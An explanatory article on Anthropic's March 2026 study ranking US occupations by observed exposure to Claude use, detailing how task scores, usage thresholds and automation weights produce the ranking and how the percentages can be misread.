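# The jobs most and least exposed to AI in Anthropic's March 2026 ranking

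## The March 2026 study and its ranking

On March 5, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, published a study that ranks US occupations by how much of each job's work already appears in people's use of Claude. Computer programmers ranked first, with a score of 74.5%. Cooks, lifeguards and bartenders were among the occupations that scored zero, which together employ about 30% of US workers.

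Claude, like OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and code. The ranking covers what LLMs, and Claude in particular, do at work. It leaves out robots, self-driving cars and all other automation.

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, wrote the study. McCrory is head of economics (Fortune, 2026). They wanted to detect early whether AI is putting people out of work, and which people. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) begins with the poor record of earlier attempts to identify jobs at risk. One prominent study judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to being moved abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate. Even in hindsight, the causes of job losses can be hard to determine. Studies of industrial robots reach opposite conclusions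 about employment, and economists still argue over how many American jobs were lost to trade with China.

AI could affect jobs slowly, as trade with China did. When COVID-19 arrived, unemployment jumped within weeks and the cause was obvious without sophisticated statistics. A slower change is much harder to detect because trade policy and the business cycle affect the same numbers. Massenkoff made this point to Axios (*Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector*), adding that AI's effects might be similarly unclear in aggregate statistics at first. Anthropic therefore published the ranking "before meaningful effects have emerged" and plans to repeat the analysis from time to time. Fixing the list in advance helps because an economist who waits for layoffs and then looks for a pattern in them will probably find one, whether or not AI had anything to do with it. The study's first check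 of the employment data found little, apart from tentative signs of slower hiring among young workers.

Anthropic has a stake in the findings because it sells the product whose use it is measuring, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the most vocal in warning that AI will disrupt employment. It put the scores for individual tasks and occupations online, where outside researchers can check and reuse them. It has corrected the study once. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that on March 8 Anthropic fixed two reversed labels on a chart of young workers' job starts. The error did not involve the ranking.

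### Occupations, tasks and exposure

Economists who study technology and work tend to treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, since a new tool usually takes over only some parts of a job. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of teaching. AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so teachers count as less exposed than workers who could do their entire job remotely. An occupation's exposure depends on how exposed each of its tasks is and how much of the working day each task takes up.

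Different occupations also share tasks. When Anthropic (2025) first set out its approach, it gave the example of spotting visual patterns, which designers, photographers, security screeners and radiologists all do. Software that gets good at this task can do part of all four jobs without being able to do any of them in full.

Measuring a job's exposure requires a list of its tasks. In the United States, that list comes from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database that the U.S. Department of Labor sponsors. Its compilers draw on workers in each job, occupational experts, employers' job postings and several other sources. Massenkoff and McCrory work with around 800 occupations. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, by the MIT researchers Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), bases its own exposure index on a more recent version of O\*NET, which covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task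 pairs, or about twenty tasks per job.

The entries are short and leave out a good deal about the tools, the setting and the difficulty of the work. For example, one barista task is slicing fruits, vegetables, desserts or meats for food service, and one task for political scientists is drafting legislative proposals and writing speeches and policy papers. The same three researchers criticize this lack of detail in an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), arguing that an AI model asked to rate such a bare description may invent the missing context. Every exposure score that starts from O\*NET, including Anthropic's, inherits some of this vagueness.

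The study's other input is a record of what people do with Claude, which Anthropic has published since February 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets that match samples of Claude use to O\*NET tasks. For the first report, an automated tool called Clio assigned each of about one million conversations to the O\*NET task that fitted it best, without letting the researchers read the conversations. Computer and mathematical work accounted for 37.2% of the conversations, though only 3.4% of US workers have jobs in that category. Farming, fishing and forestry accounted for 0.1%. The report also supported the case for looking at tasks, since about 36% of occupations showed some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4% showed it in three-quarters or more.

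Clio matches conversations to tasks rather than people to jobs. If a marketing manager asks Claude to repair a piece of code, the request counts toward a programming task even though no programmer was involved. In the June 2026 edition of its Index, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it cannot conclusively identify the jobs of the people making the requests. A high score for programmers therefore shows that people use Claude for the sort of work programmers do, but it is weaker evidence about what programmers themselves are doing.

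The March study uses two rounds of Index data, from August and November 2025, so it does not reflect later changes in how people use Claude. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting a shift from back-and-forth conversation towards long tasks that Claude carries out with little supervision. The shift was large enough that the company had to revise how it collected the data.

### The ranking

Earlier rankings were mostly based on judgments by people or AI models about which tasks an LLM could speed up, whether or not anyone was using it for them. Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, which they call observed exposure, counts a task only if it passes that test and also appears often enough in work-related Claude use. It gives more weight where Claude does the task outright than where it assists a person.

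The table shows the ten occupations that the study puts at the top, and the six it names as examples from the bottom.

| Place | Occupation | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computer programmers | 74.5% |
| 2 | Customer service representatives | 70.1% |
| 3 | Data entry keyers | 67.1% |
| 4 | Medical records specialists | 66.7% |
| 5 | Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 64.8% |
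| 6 | Sales representatives, wholesale and manufacturing, except technical and scientific products | 62.8% |
| 7 | Financial and investment analysts | 57.2% |
| 8 | Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 51.9% |
| 9 | Information security analysts | 48.6% |
| 10 | Computer user support specialists | 46.8% |
| Joint last | Cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders, dishwashers, dressing room attendants | 0% |

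Harici's *Anthropic study finds AI adoption remains well below its technical potential* gives the scores to one decimal place, and they agree with the rounded list in CBS News' *Anthropic is tracking which jobs are most exposed to AI*. Many news reports misleadingly shortened the sixth entry to "sales reps". The category's full title, given in Yanatma's *How AI will reshape work* (2026), shows that it covers people who sell goods for wholesalers and manufacturers, not shop assistants.

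Four of the ten most exposed occupations are computing jobs. Scores fall from 74.5% in first place to 46.8% in tenth, and most occupations are near the bottom of the scale. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) puts the study's mean score at 8.0%, so computer user support specialists, in tenth place, score nearly six times the average.

Anthropic's top ten chart leaves out two occupations that Mouchel and colleagues, in their paper on evidence and model priors, list among those with the most observed exposure. They are medical transcriptionists, at 63.6%, and database architects, at 57.9%. Those scores would put them sixth and eighth, and push information security analysts and computer user support specialists out of the top ten. Massenkoff and McCrory do not explain the omission in their main text. Including the two occupations would change little about the kind of work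 that scores high, but the exact ranks from sixth place down deserve less weight than the decimals suggest.

The percentages are also easy to misread. CBS News defined a job's exposure as the share of its tasks that AI could potentially speed up or help with, which describes the older, capability-based kind of score. The 74.5% for programmers is not their chance of losing their jobs. Mouchel and colleagues say plainly in their work on exposure indices that exposure is neither displacement nor a forecast of wages. Massenkoff and McCrory are less careful with the label and introduce observed exposure as a measure of "AI displacement risk", which is a hypothesis about what the score will turn out to predict. The score doesn't record whether workers have been displaced, and a job could score high because Claude makes the people in it faster and more valuable.

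The study does not rank occupations within the zero-exposure group. They all have the same score because their tasks came up too rarely in the Claude data to count, so the study provides no basis for calling lifeguards safer than cooks. Harici adds electricians and nurses to the study's six examples, but Massenkoff and McCrory name neither. Axios reported that roughly 30% of occupations fall below the threshold, but the study's figure is 30% of workers. The two shares can differ widely, since some occupations employ millions of people and others a few thousand.

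A zero here means no measurable exposure to an LLM and doesn't cover exposure to other machines. Quite different jobs are exposed in Anthropic's index for robots, published six months later, on September 30, 2026. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can already perform about three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings, and driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to them. Robots are currently price-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks.

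### The evidence for testing it

The ranking comes from usage logs. Their great advantage over expert guesses is that they record real behavior, but each set of logs covers only one company's product. Mouchel and colleagues point out that low Claude usage does not mean AI cannot help with a task, because people who do it may be using another model or a specialized service. They give lawyers as a likely example. Logs from other products, such as Microsoft's Copilot, are one way to check.

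Capability ratings cover every task, including those nobody has yet tried to give to an AI, so they can be much higher than actual use would suggest. The most widely used set, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced in 2023, gives general pediatricians an exposure of 48%, which Mouchel and colleagues suggest may be too high. Massenkoff and McCrory use these ratings to decide which tasks can count in Anthropic's ranking, so some agreement between the ratings and the ranking is built in.

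In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users on how much of their own work AI could do entirely by itself, and it linked about 9,700 of the responses to records of how those people use Claude. Unlike the usage logs, a survey can cover work done without Claude and ties each answer to a person whose job is known. But this one reached only people who already use Claude, and about 30% of them work in computing, compared with 4% of US workers. Surveys of the whole workforce are more useful for judging the jobs at the bottom of the list, in which few people use Claude.

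Labor-market records are another source of evidence. The Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of US households, shows who is out of work and what job they last held. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year employment projections for each occupation, and payroll companies record whom employers hire and what they pay. These records come closest to what most people want to know when they look up their own job in the table. But they are slow to show gradual change, and much besides AI affects them, so Massenkoff and McCrory compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the zero-exposure group over the same months.

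## How an occupation's score is calculated

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight given to tasks that take up more of the working day. A task scores zero if it fails either the feasibility test or the usage test. Otherwise, it scores between 0.5 and 1, depending on how much of the use is automated.

Massenkoff and McCrory describe the calculation in words and put the mathematics in a technical appendix. Mouchel and colleagues give the full formula. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* gives a shorter account with the same threshold and weights.

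### Matching conversations to tasks

The calculation starts with Clio, the tool that assigns conversations to O\*NET tasks. Clio represents each conversation and task description as a point in the same mathematical space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then assigns each conversation to the nearest task (Yin and Ogut, 2026, *Who Uses AI?*), regardless of the user's job.

Even the closest matching task can be a poor fit for a request. Many requests to AI are generic, such as rewording an email or summarizing a document, and dozens of occupations include such tasks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compare chat logs with a nationally representative survey of workers and conclude that the logs tend to overcount generic activities that many occupations share. Massenkoff and McCrory address part of the problem by splitting the count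 between tasks whose descriptions mean nearly the same thing. If 300 requests fitted two such tasks equally well, an even split would give each task 150.

The August and November 2025 data include work-related conversations in Anthropic's own apps, along with API traffic, the requests that companies' software sends directly to Claude. The August data cover one week, August 4 to 11, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. Work that peaks at another time of year, such as preparing tax returns in the spring, was probably less likely to show up.

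### Which tasks an LLM could speed up

Use alone does not earn a task a score. The task must also have a high enough value of β, the measure of theoretical exposure in Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings. The scale has three values:

- β = 1 if an LLM on its own could at least halve the time the task takes, at the same quality.
- β = 0.5 if it could do so only with additional tools or software built on top of it.
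- β = 0 if neither would halve the time.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that these ratings reflect what LLMs could do in early 2023 and could be updated. The LLM that Eloundou and colleagues had in mind could take in no more than 2,000 words at once and had no access to recent facts. Looking up information or processing an image required extra software. Later studies mostly use the ratings that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced from the task descriptions, without any evidence about how the work is done.

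Mouchel and colleagues have tried updating the 2023 ratings. They gave seven openly available models recent news and research passages about each task, and told them to assume a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. Six of the seven models put more tasks in the top category than GPT-4, which had put 13.5% there. But they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the category that needs extra software or image processing, compared with 41.4% in the 2023 ratings. In the version of the index that the researchers tuned to Claude usage, market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

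Anthropic's calculation is less sensitive to such changes than it might seem, because β only determines which tasks are included. A task rated 0.5 counts as much as a task rated 1, and only tasks rated 0, about 44% of the total, are excluded.

Massenkoff and McCrory offer some support for using the old ratings. Across four Index reports, tasks rated 1 account for 68% of Claude use, though only about one task in seven has that rating. Tasks rated 0 account for just 3%, and those in between for the other 29%. But Mouchel and colleagues found that, among feasible tasks, β was close to chance at separating those with enough Claude use to score from those without it. A few very popular tasks, such as writing code, may explain most of the 68%. If so, it makes sense to treat the two upper ratings alike.

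The entry requirement can also produce errors. A task that GPT-4 rated 0 in 2023 still scores zero even if people now use Claude heavily for it. Given the 3% figure, such tasks probably make up a small part of total use, but they could substantially affect a particular occupation's score.

The opposite error is also possible, since people may use Claude for a task without coming close to halving the time it takes. Of 1,288 tasks with a positive score in Anthropic's data, the seven newer models, averaged equally, rated 159 as not feasible. Mouchel and colleagues examined the tasks on which their index and Claude usage disagree in this way. They found that most include some drafting or documentation, but that the time-consuming part is something else. Such a task counts as covered because people use Claude for the drafting or documentation.

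Other tasks are feasible but do not appear in the usage data. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorizing drug refills and providing prescription information to pharmacies. They think this task's β of 1 is probably right, but they have not observed Claude doing it. They suggest that feasible tasks may be missing from the data for reasons such as legal constraints, specific software requirements, and the need for a person to verify the result. The drug-refill task therefore adds nothing to the observed exposure of the people who do it. If a pharmacy chain began sending these requests to Claude, the score could rise without any improvement in the technology.

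### The minimum amount of use

A feasible task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in the work-related data. That is about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies a total of roughly four million conversations and requests. Mouchel and colleagues say the minimum protects privacy and reliability. A handful of conversations could easily be misclassified, and publishing very small counts could reveal something about the users.

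The usage requirement removes far more tasks than the feasibility requirement. Only about 14% of the tasks rated feasible also have enough usage. Of the 17,992 distinct tasks in Anthropic's published file, 1,354 (7.5%) score above zero.

A task with fewer than 100 uses scores zero, and one with 100 or more scores at least 0.5. Tasks with 100 and 100,000 uses get the same score if the automated share is the same. Programmers rank first because people use Claude for tasks that fill most of a programmer's working time, and because much of that use is automated, not simply because people write so much code with Claude.

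The minimum is also the same however many people do a task. A task that millions of office workers do every day can reach 100 uses with very little use per worker, while one done by a few thousand specialists needs much more from each. A small occupation can therefore score zero even if its members use Claude fairly often. Splitting uses between similar tasks can also produce a zero, because 150 uses divided evenly between two tasks leave both below the minimum.

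### Automated and augmentative use

Once a task qualifies, its score depends on how people use Claude for it. In automated use, a person or company hands over the task for Claude to complete. In augmentative use, a person works through the task with Claude, for example by refining a draft over several exchanges. Massenkoff and McCrory give automated use full weight and augmentative use half weight, because they expect automated use to better predict effects on jobs.

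Most tasks have some of each, so their scores fall between 0.5 and 1. Mouchel and colleagues give the rule, which can be written as follows:

task score = ½ + ½ × (*W* × *s* + *P*) / (*W* + *P*)

Here *W* is the number of work-related conversations about the task in Anthropic's apps, *s* is the share of those conversations that are automated, and *P* is the number of API requests. Suppose a task has 600 conversations, 30% of them automated, and 400 API requests. The automated total is 180 + 400 = 580 out of 1,000, and the task scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.79.

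The formula counts all API traffic as automated, on the reasoning that a company that has connected Claude to its own software has built it more deeply into its work. That is plausible as a general rule, but the software may also pass Claude's answer to an employee who checks and rewrites it, and the formula would still count that request in full. This assumption has more effect on the scores of occupations whose tasks appear mainly in API traffic, such as customer service representatives.

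### Averaging over the working day

The last step combines the task scores into a score for the occupation:

occupation score = Σ (*time share* × *task score*) / Σ *time share*

Σ means adding up the values for all the occupation's tasks, including those that score zero. If the time shares add up to 1, dividing by the bottom of the fraction doesn't change the result.

The time shares are among the weakest inputs. O\*NET lists the tasks in a job but not how many hours people spend on each, and Yin and Ogut point out that no representative source on workers links tasks to hours. Massenkoff and McCrory asked Claude to estimate the shares. Mouchel and colleagues instead derive theirs from workers' own answers to O\*NET surveys, which ask how relevant each task is and how often they do it. But frequency is only a rough guide to time. A worker might answer ten emails a day in half an hour and spend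 the rest of the day on one report.

For some occupations, the choice of weights matters a lot. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) gives the example of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers. Only 37% of their tasks are highly exposed to AI on the measure it uses, but those tasks take up an estimated 89% of their time. Weighting by time also changed which occupations were among the 25 most exposed. These figures are for what AI could do. For observed exposure, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports that Massenkoff and McCrory found their estimates were not sensitive to the time weighting. Both findings can be true, because a few of the roughly 800 scores could change a lot without much effect on the overall results. The overall finding is therefore less reassuring for someone looking up a single job.

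### A worked example

In a hypothetical job, people spend 50% of their time on tasks that Claude users fully automate, 30% on tasks that Claude only assists with, and 20% on a task that does not qualify. The job's score is 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.65, or 65%.

To see how the threshold works, suppose the assisted 30% consists of two tasks. One takes 20% of the working day and appears 400 times in the data, and the other takes 10% and appears 150 times. The task that does not qualify is feasible but appears only 80 times, always in augmentative use. The automated tasks appear thousands of times. The table shows how the job's score changes under different rules.

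| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rules | 0.50 + 0.15 + 0 | 65% |
| Augmentative use counts in full | 0.50 + 0.30 + 0 | 80% |
| Augmentative use counts for a quarter | 0.50 + 0.075 + 0 | 57.5% |
| Augmentative use does not count | 0.50 + 0 + 0 | 50% |
| Minimum of 200 uses | 0.50 + 0.10 + 0 | 60% |
| Minimum of 50 uses | 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10 | 75% |

The score ranges from 50% to 80% across the rows, though the job and Claude stay the same. Small differences in the data can affect the score as much as the rules do. Another 20 conversations about the task that does not qualify, out of four million in total, would raise the job's score by ten points, to 75%, under Anthropic's own minimum of 100.

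The weight on augmentative use can also reverse the order of two jobs. A second job with 65% of its time in fully automated tasks and no other use of Claude would score 65% whatever the weight, so the two jobs tie under Anthropic's rules. If augmentative use counted in full, the first job would lead by 15 points, and if it didn't count at all, the first job would trail by 15. The right weight depends on how much more automation affects employment than assistance does. Data on AI use alone can't settle that, and the ranking is supposed to help economists find it out.

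Each qualifying task scores between 0.5 and 1, so the share of working time spent on qualifying tasks is at least the occupation's score and at most twice that score. For computer user support specialists, who score 46.8%, the share is between 46.8% and 93.6%. For programmers, it is between 74.5% and 100%. The programmers' score cannot come from assistance alone, which would give at most 50%. Even if all their tasks qualified, the automated share of use would have to average at least 49% to produce a score of 74.5%. These limits rely on Claude's estimates of working time.

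### Stable ranks and uncertain levels

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge "judgment calls involved at every step". They list four: how β should enter the formula, how much use counts as significant, how to treat rare tasks that closely resemble popular ones, and how much more automation should count than augmentation. They compared the rankings produced by many different answers, using the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on order and equals 1 when they match exactly. They call the correlations "exceedingly high".

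This result means that programmers' place at the top of the list and cooks' place at the bottom do not depend on one arbitrary choice. But a correlation across some 800 occupations mostly reflects the broad order, so it can stay very high even if several jobs in the top ten change places.

The percentages could be wrong even if the ranks are stable. Halving every score in the table would put programmers at about 37% instead of 74.5%, but the order would stay the same, so the Spearman correlation between the original and halved scores would be 1.

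Mouchel and colleagues compared the 2023 ratings and four versions of their own index with Anthropic's occupation scores. All five had nearly the same rank correlation with Anthropic's scores, between 0.69 and 0.70. But the number of US workers in occupations with an exposure above 0.5 ranged from 30.1 million in one version to 69.0 million in another. An official would therefore get a similar answer from each version about which occupations to watch, but very different answers about how many workers to plan for.

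A single scoring choice can produce such a difference. Eloundou and colleagues give half credit to tasks that an LLM could speed up only with extra software. Giving those tasks full credit raises the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings from 36.2 million to 74.1 million. With the same change made to both, the rank correlation between those ratings and the MIT researchers' calibrated index stays at 0.92. It falls to 0.54 if the tasks get no credit, so the order of occupations is stable only under some scoring choices.

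Massenkoff and McCrory's robustness check is also limited to choices about how to process a given set of Claude data, so it cannot reveal a distortion in the data themselves. Yin and Ogut find that exposure rankings built from Anthropic's usage data change from one round to the next, partly because the mix of Claude users changes.

Massenkoff and McCrory's employment tests depend mostly on how occupations rank, since they compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the zero-exposure group. But the usage minimum determines who is in that second group. With a lower minimum, some of the 30% of workers who are in it would get a positive score, and the comparison would involve different people.

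### Misreadings of a score

The calculation uses no data on layoffs, hiring or pay, so a score of 75% does not mean a worker has a 75% chance of losing their job. It also does not mean that 75% of programmers use AI. The 100 uses that qualify a task could come from 100 people or from one company's software, so an occupation could score 75% even if only a minority of its workers used Claude.

The score also does not measure time saved. The 2023 ratings concern whether an LLM could halve the time a task takes, but no step of the calculation measures how long the work takes with or without Claude. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026), which links Anthropic's task scores to working conditions, warns that averages of these scores are not percentages of workers using AI or shares of work time automated. Yu calls the measure a hybrid, which is more accurate than Anthropic's name, "observed exposure",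 because only part of it is observed. The rest comes from the 2023 ratings, the estimated time shares and the chosen weights.

A task scores 0.5 if 100 people in the sample asked Claude for help with it and none handed it over completely, even if millions of others did it without AI. That score doesn't mean Claude was handling half of the work, so *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* is wrong to interpret a task's score as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling in late 2025.

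The March score also counts Claude's failed attempts at a task as much as its successful ones. In its January 2026 Index report, Anthropic recalculated job exposure using Claude's estimated success rates, which fall as tasks get longer, and got different results. Claude performed well across large parts of some jobs, including those of data entry keyers and database architects.

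## Usage logs: the most exposed occupations

Anthropic's task-level data for May 2026 illustrate why heavy use does not guarantee a high score. Document management specialists' tasks account for the largest share of Claude use, at 5.1%, followed by librarians' tasks at 4.2%. Computer programmers' tasks are joint ninth, at 1.7%. But 11 of the programmers' 17 tasks have usage figures, compared with only 7 of the librarians' 30.

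The May data are newer than the March scores, which rest on one week in August 2025 and one in November. A task with figures in May may have fallen short of the 100 work-related uses it needed in 2025, and a task that met that threshold may have no figures in May. The May data still show which parts of a job people give to Claude, and whether they hand the work over or do it with Claude. For customer service, data entry, medical records and marketing, the link between particular tasks and the score is partly or wholly inferred from O\*NET's task lists and from similar tasks in other occupations.

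### Computer programmers

Software work made up the largest share of the logs behind the ranking. In November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 34% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and 46% of API traffic, according to Anthropic's January 2026 report. The most common task in both was modifying software to correct errors, at 6% of conversations and about 10% of API requests.

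The table gives May 2026 figures for the eleven programming tasks. The first column of numbers is the share of use that Anthropic classes as automated, and the other two break that share down by pattern.

| Programmers' task | Automated use | Handed over outright | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that networks and equipment respond to a program | 96% | 78% | 15% |
| Running trials of programs | 89% | 48% | 41% |
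| Documenting code | 77% | 40% | 36% |
| Correcting errors and rechecking | 74% | 17% | 56% |
| Writing, updating and maintaining programs | 72% | 24% | 47% |
| Revising, repairing or expanding existing programs | 67% | 27% | 40% |
| Writing manuals for users | 65% | 56% | 8% |
| Writing and reviewing programs from charts and diagrams | 62% | 21% | 40% |
| Developing websites | 52% | 34% | 18% |
| Preparing workflow charts and turning them into code | 51% | 39% | 12% |
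| Training junior programmers | 38% | 8% | 31% |

In a feedback loop, Claude does the work and the person reports the result, for example by pasting in an error message from the new code. This is the main pattern when people correct errors, write programs or revise old ones. Anthropic counts feedback loops as automated use, even though the person may be busy throughout. Under the March formula, the eleven tasks would have an average score of about 84%, compared with 68% if feedback loops counted as assistance.

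Coding tools raise the automated share. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, can edit files and run programs itself. In a study of how developers use it, Anthropic found that 79% of Claude Code conversations were automated, compared with 49% on Claude.ai. Feedback loops made up 35.8% of Claude Code conversations and 21.3% of those on Claude.ai. Anthropic divides its November 2025 data into Claude.ai conversations and API traffic, with no separate file for Claude Code, so it is unclear how much the tool contributes to the programmers' score.

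Six of the programmers' tasks have no figures for May. Five of them involve dealing with other people:

- clarifying with managers and engineers what a program is for
- helping computer operators and systems analysts with problems
- supervising other programmers
- training users
- working with manufacturers and users on new programming methods

The sixth is maintaining systems software, which is a kind of programming. People almost certainly use Claude for it, but the method that matches conversations to tasks probably assigns their requests to a more general programming task.

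The eleven covered tasks would have to fill about 89% of a programmer's working time to produce a score of 74.5%, leaving less than an hour of an eight-hour day for all other tasks. The share of time may be lower, because the March formula counts every API request as automated and a lot of coding use comes through the API, but it can't be below 74.5%. Many professional programmers would find even 74.5% too high.

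The 74.5% score is more plausible for computer programmers as officially defined. In the US occupational classification, programmers write, modify and test code, working from specifications that software developers or others have drawn up. Software developers study what users need and design the software. BLS counted about 121,000 programmers and about 1.7 million software developers in 2024. Most people commonly called programmers are therefore counted as developers, so the 74.5% does not apply to them. Developers are not in the top ten, so they presumably score below the 46.8% in tenth place.

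Programmers score 74.5%, while computer and mathematical jobs as a whole average 33%. The average weights each occupation by employment, and programmers are only about one in forty of the category's roughly five million workers, so their score adds less than two points. Developers count for 14 times as much, and their job includes analysis and design that a request for code does not cover. The category also includes network administrators, statisticians and others who spend much of their day on work other than programming.

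The classification separates programmers from developers more sharply than most offices do, and the logs do not distinguish them. A developer who asks Claude to write a program may add to the count for a programmer's task. Some evidence suggests that the people making such requests do at least work in computing. US states with a larger share of computer and mathematical workers use Claude more per person, and Anthropic found that this share alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states. Weekly patterns of use also fit. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that the uses of Claude Code that drop most at weekends include backend architecture, debugging and data storage, while gaming and trading projects gain.

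During 2025, use also shifted toward writing new code, the core of the programmer's job. Anthropic's September 2025 report shows that between January and August, the share of Claude.ai conversations about creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. The shift matters for the work, but it hardly affects the exposure score because both kinds of task were already far above the minimum.

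### Customer service representatives

Much of the use in customer service comes from companies. Massenkoff and McCrory link the occupation's 70.1% score to its main tasks, which they increasingly see in "first-party" API traffic, meaning requests that do not go through another firm's cloud service. Typically, a customer types a question on a company's website, and the company's software sends it to Claude with the relevant policies or account details. Claude's answer goes to the customer or to an employee who checks it first.

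Massenkoff and McCrory do not name the main tasks. O\*NET's list for the job includes giving customers information about products and services, taking orders, keeping records of inquiries and complaints, and resolving complaints about service or bills. These are the most likely candidates, and similar tasks in other occupations had substantial use in May 2026. Automated use made up 62% of the total both for cashiers giving customers information and resolving their complaints and for sales representatives helping clients with problems after a sale. The share was only 29% for another cashiers' task, answering questions about procedures and policies. In most of those conversations, someone is using Claude to learn how something works, so the user seems more like a customer than a cashier.

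The uncovered part of the job probably involves taking phone calls and handling money. There are no May figures for cashiers answering calls, issuing refunds or processing returns, or for rental clerks taking orders by phone. An LLM can decide whether a refund is due, but to let it issue one, a company has to connect it to the payment system and accept the cost of its mistakes. Anthropic concluded in its September 2025 report that getting the right information to the model may be a bottleneck for some businesses, which would first have to pay to modernize their data.

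The customer service score depends a good deal on the rule that all API requests count as automated, and Anthropic's own classification suggests that this rule overstates automation. In August 2025, 77% of API use followed an automated pattern, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. If all customer service use came through the API and 77% of it were automated, each qualifying task would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.885 instead of 1, and the occupation's score would fall from 70.1% to about 62%. The correction would be smaller if less of the use came through the API. Other occupations with API traffic would also lose points, so customer service might remain in second place.

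Office and administrative tasks, a category that includes customer service and data entry, made up 13% of API traffic in November 2025, up three percentage points from August. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that businesses are automating routine work such as managing email, processing documents and updating customer records.

When a company's software sends a customer's question to Claude, there may be no customer service representative involved, whereas a programmer who uses Claude is still taking part in the work. This makes customer service the clearest case in the top five of Claude doing a job's work in place of a worker. That doesn't necessarily mean a worker lost anything. Some of those customers would otherwise have spoken to an employee, but others would have searched the website or given up, and the logs can't be used to distinguish the two groups.

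### Data entry keyers

Data entry keyers mainly read source documents, such as bills or sales reports, and enter the contents into a computer system. Massenkoff and McCrory report significant automation of this task and attribute the 67.1% score to it. A company can send Claude a scanned invoice and ask for the supplier, date and amount in a fixed format, then have its own software write them into a database. An employee can also upload the file in a chat window and ask for the same details.

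The closest match in the May 2026 data is the typists' task of producing clean text from rough drafts, corrected copies or dictation. Automation makes up 77% of its use, and in nearly all of that, people hand over the whole job. Feedback loops account for 2%, compared with 56% for correcting programmers' errors.

If entering data from documents is automated to the same degree, the task scores about 88%, and covered work would have to fill roughly three-quarters of a keyer's time for the occupation to score 67.1%. That share is plausible for a job with one dominant task, but the result depends heavily on Claude's estimate of the hours. When a single task takes up most of an occupation's time, the score depends mostly on whether that task qualifies.

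The remaining tasks on O\*NET's list include checking entries against the originals, storing finished documents and loading machines with paper or tape. An LLM can do the checking, but the other tasks are physical, and some are outdated. The list for typists, a neighboring occupation, still includes changing print wheels. Such outdated tasks can only lower a score, though probably not by much, since Claude is unlikely to have assigned them many hours.

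### Medical records specialists

Medical records specialists rank fourth, with a score of 66.7%. Massenkoff and McCrory don't explain this score in their main text, so the tasks behind it can only be inferred. According to O\*NET, these specialists compile patients' records, check them for completeness and retrieve them for medical staff. They also code the records by assigning a standard code to each diagnosis and treatment, so that hospitals can bill for it and researchers can count it.

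Coding of this kind resembles several tasks that people readily hand to Claude. Library technicians choose classification numbers and headings for books, and 90% of Claude use for that task was automated in May 2026. The figure was 89% for identifying and classifying electronic documents, 82% for retrieving electronic files, and 64% for checking data for accuracy and completeness. In each case the input is text, and the answer comes from a fixed list or an existing store.

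Some parts of the job have no such equivalent. A specialist who finds a contradictory diagnosis may have to ask the doctor what they meant. Specialists also protect confidential records and release them only to people with a right to see them, and a hospital cannot delegate its legal responsibility for that. Privacy law makes it harder to send patient data to an outside AI company, which is one reason this high score is surprising.

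One possible explanation is that the use comes from few sources. A handful of companies selling billing or record-keeping software could supply the 100 uses required for a task in an afternoon, even if most hospitals' records departments had never used Claude. This occupation's exact rank is the least certain of the top five.

### Market research analysts and marketing specialists

The official title covers both people who study markets and people who plan and promote campaigns. Their tasks in O\*NET include gathering data on customers and competitors, forecasting sales, measuring how well advertising works, and writing reports with charts to present the findings. An LLM can help with nearly all of these tasks, and it is fairly safe to infer that they account for the 64.8% score.

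People hand some tasks over to Claude more fully than others. Sales representatives' tasks include monitoring market conditions and competitors' products and prices, and in May 2026, 98% of the Claude use for this was automated. Most of that probably comes from software that runs the same search on a schedule. The automated share was 52% for researching a project's target audience, which is a task for graphic designers. It was 44% for writing promotional material, because people usually go back and forth with Claude over the wording.

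If about half of the use for marketing analysts' tasks is automated, the average task scores around 76%, and covered tasks must fill about 85% of the working day to produce the occupation's score of 64.8%. That is a larger share of the day than for data entry keyers, whose score is slightly higher. Claude's role may therefore differ greatly between jobs with nearly equal scores. It does one big task for data entry keyers with little human help, while it assists marketing analysts with almost everything.

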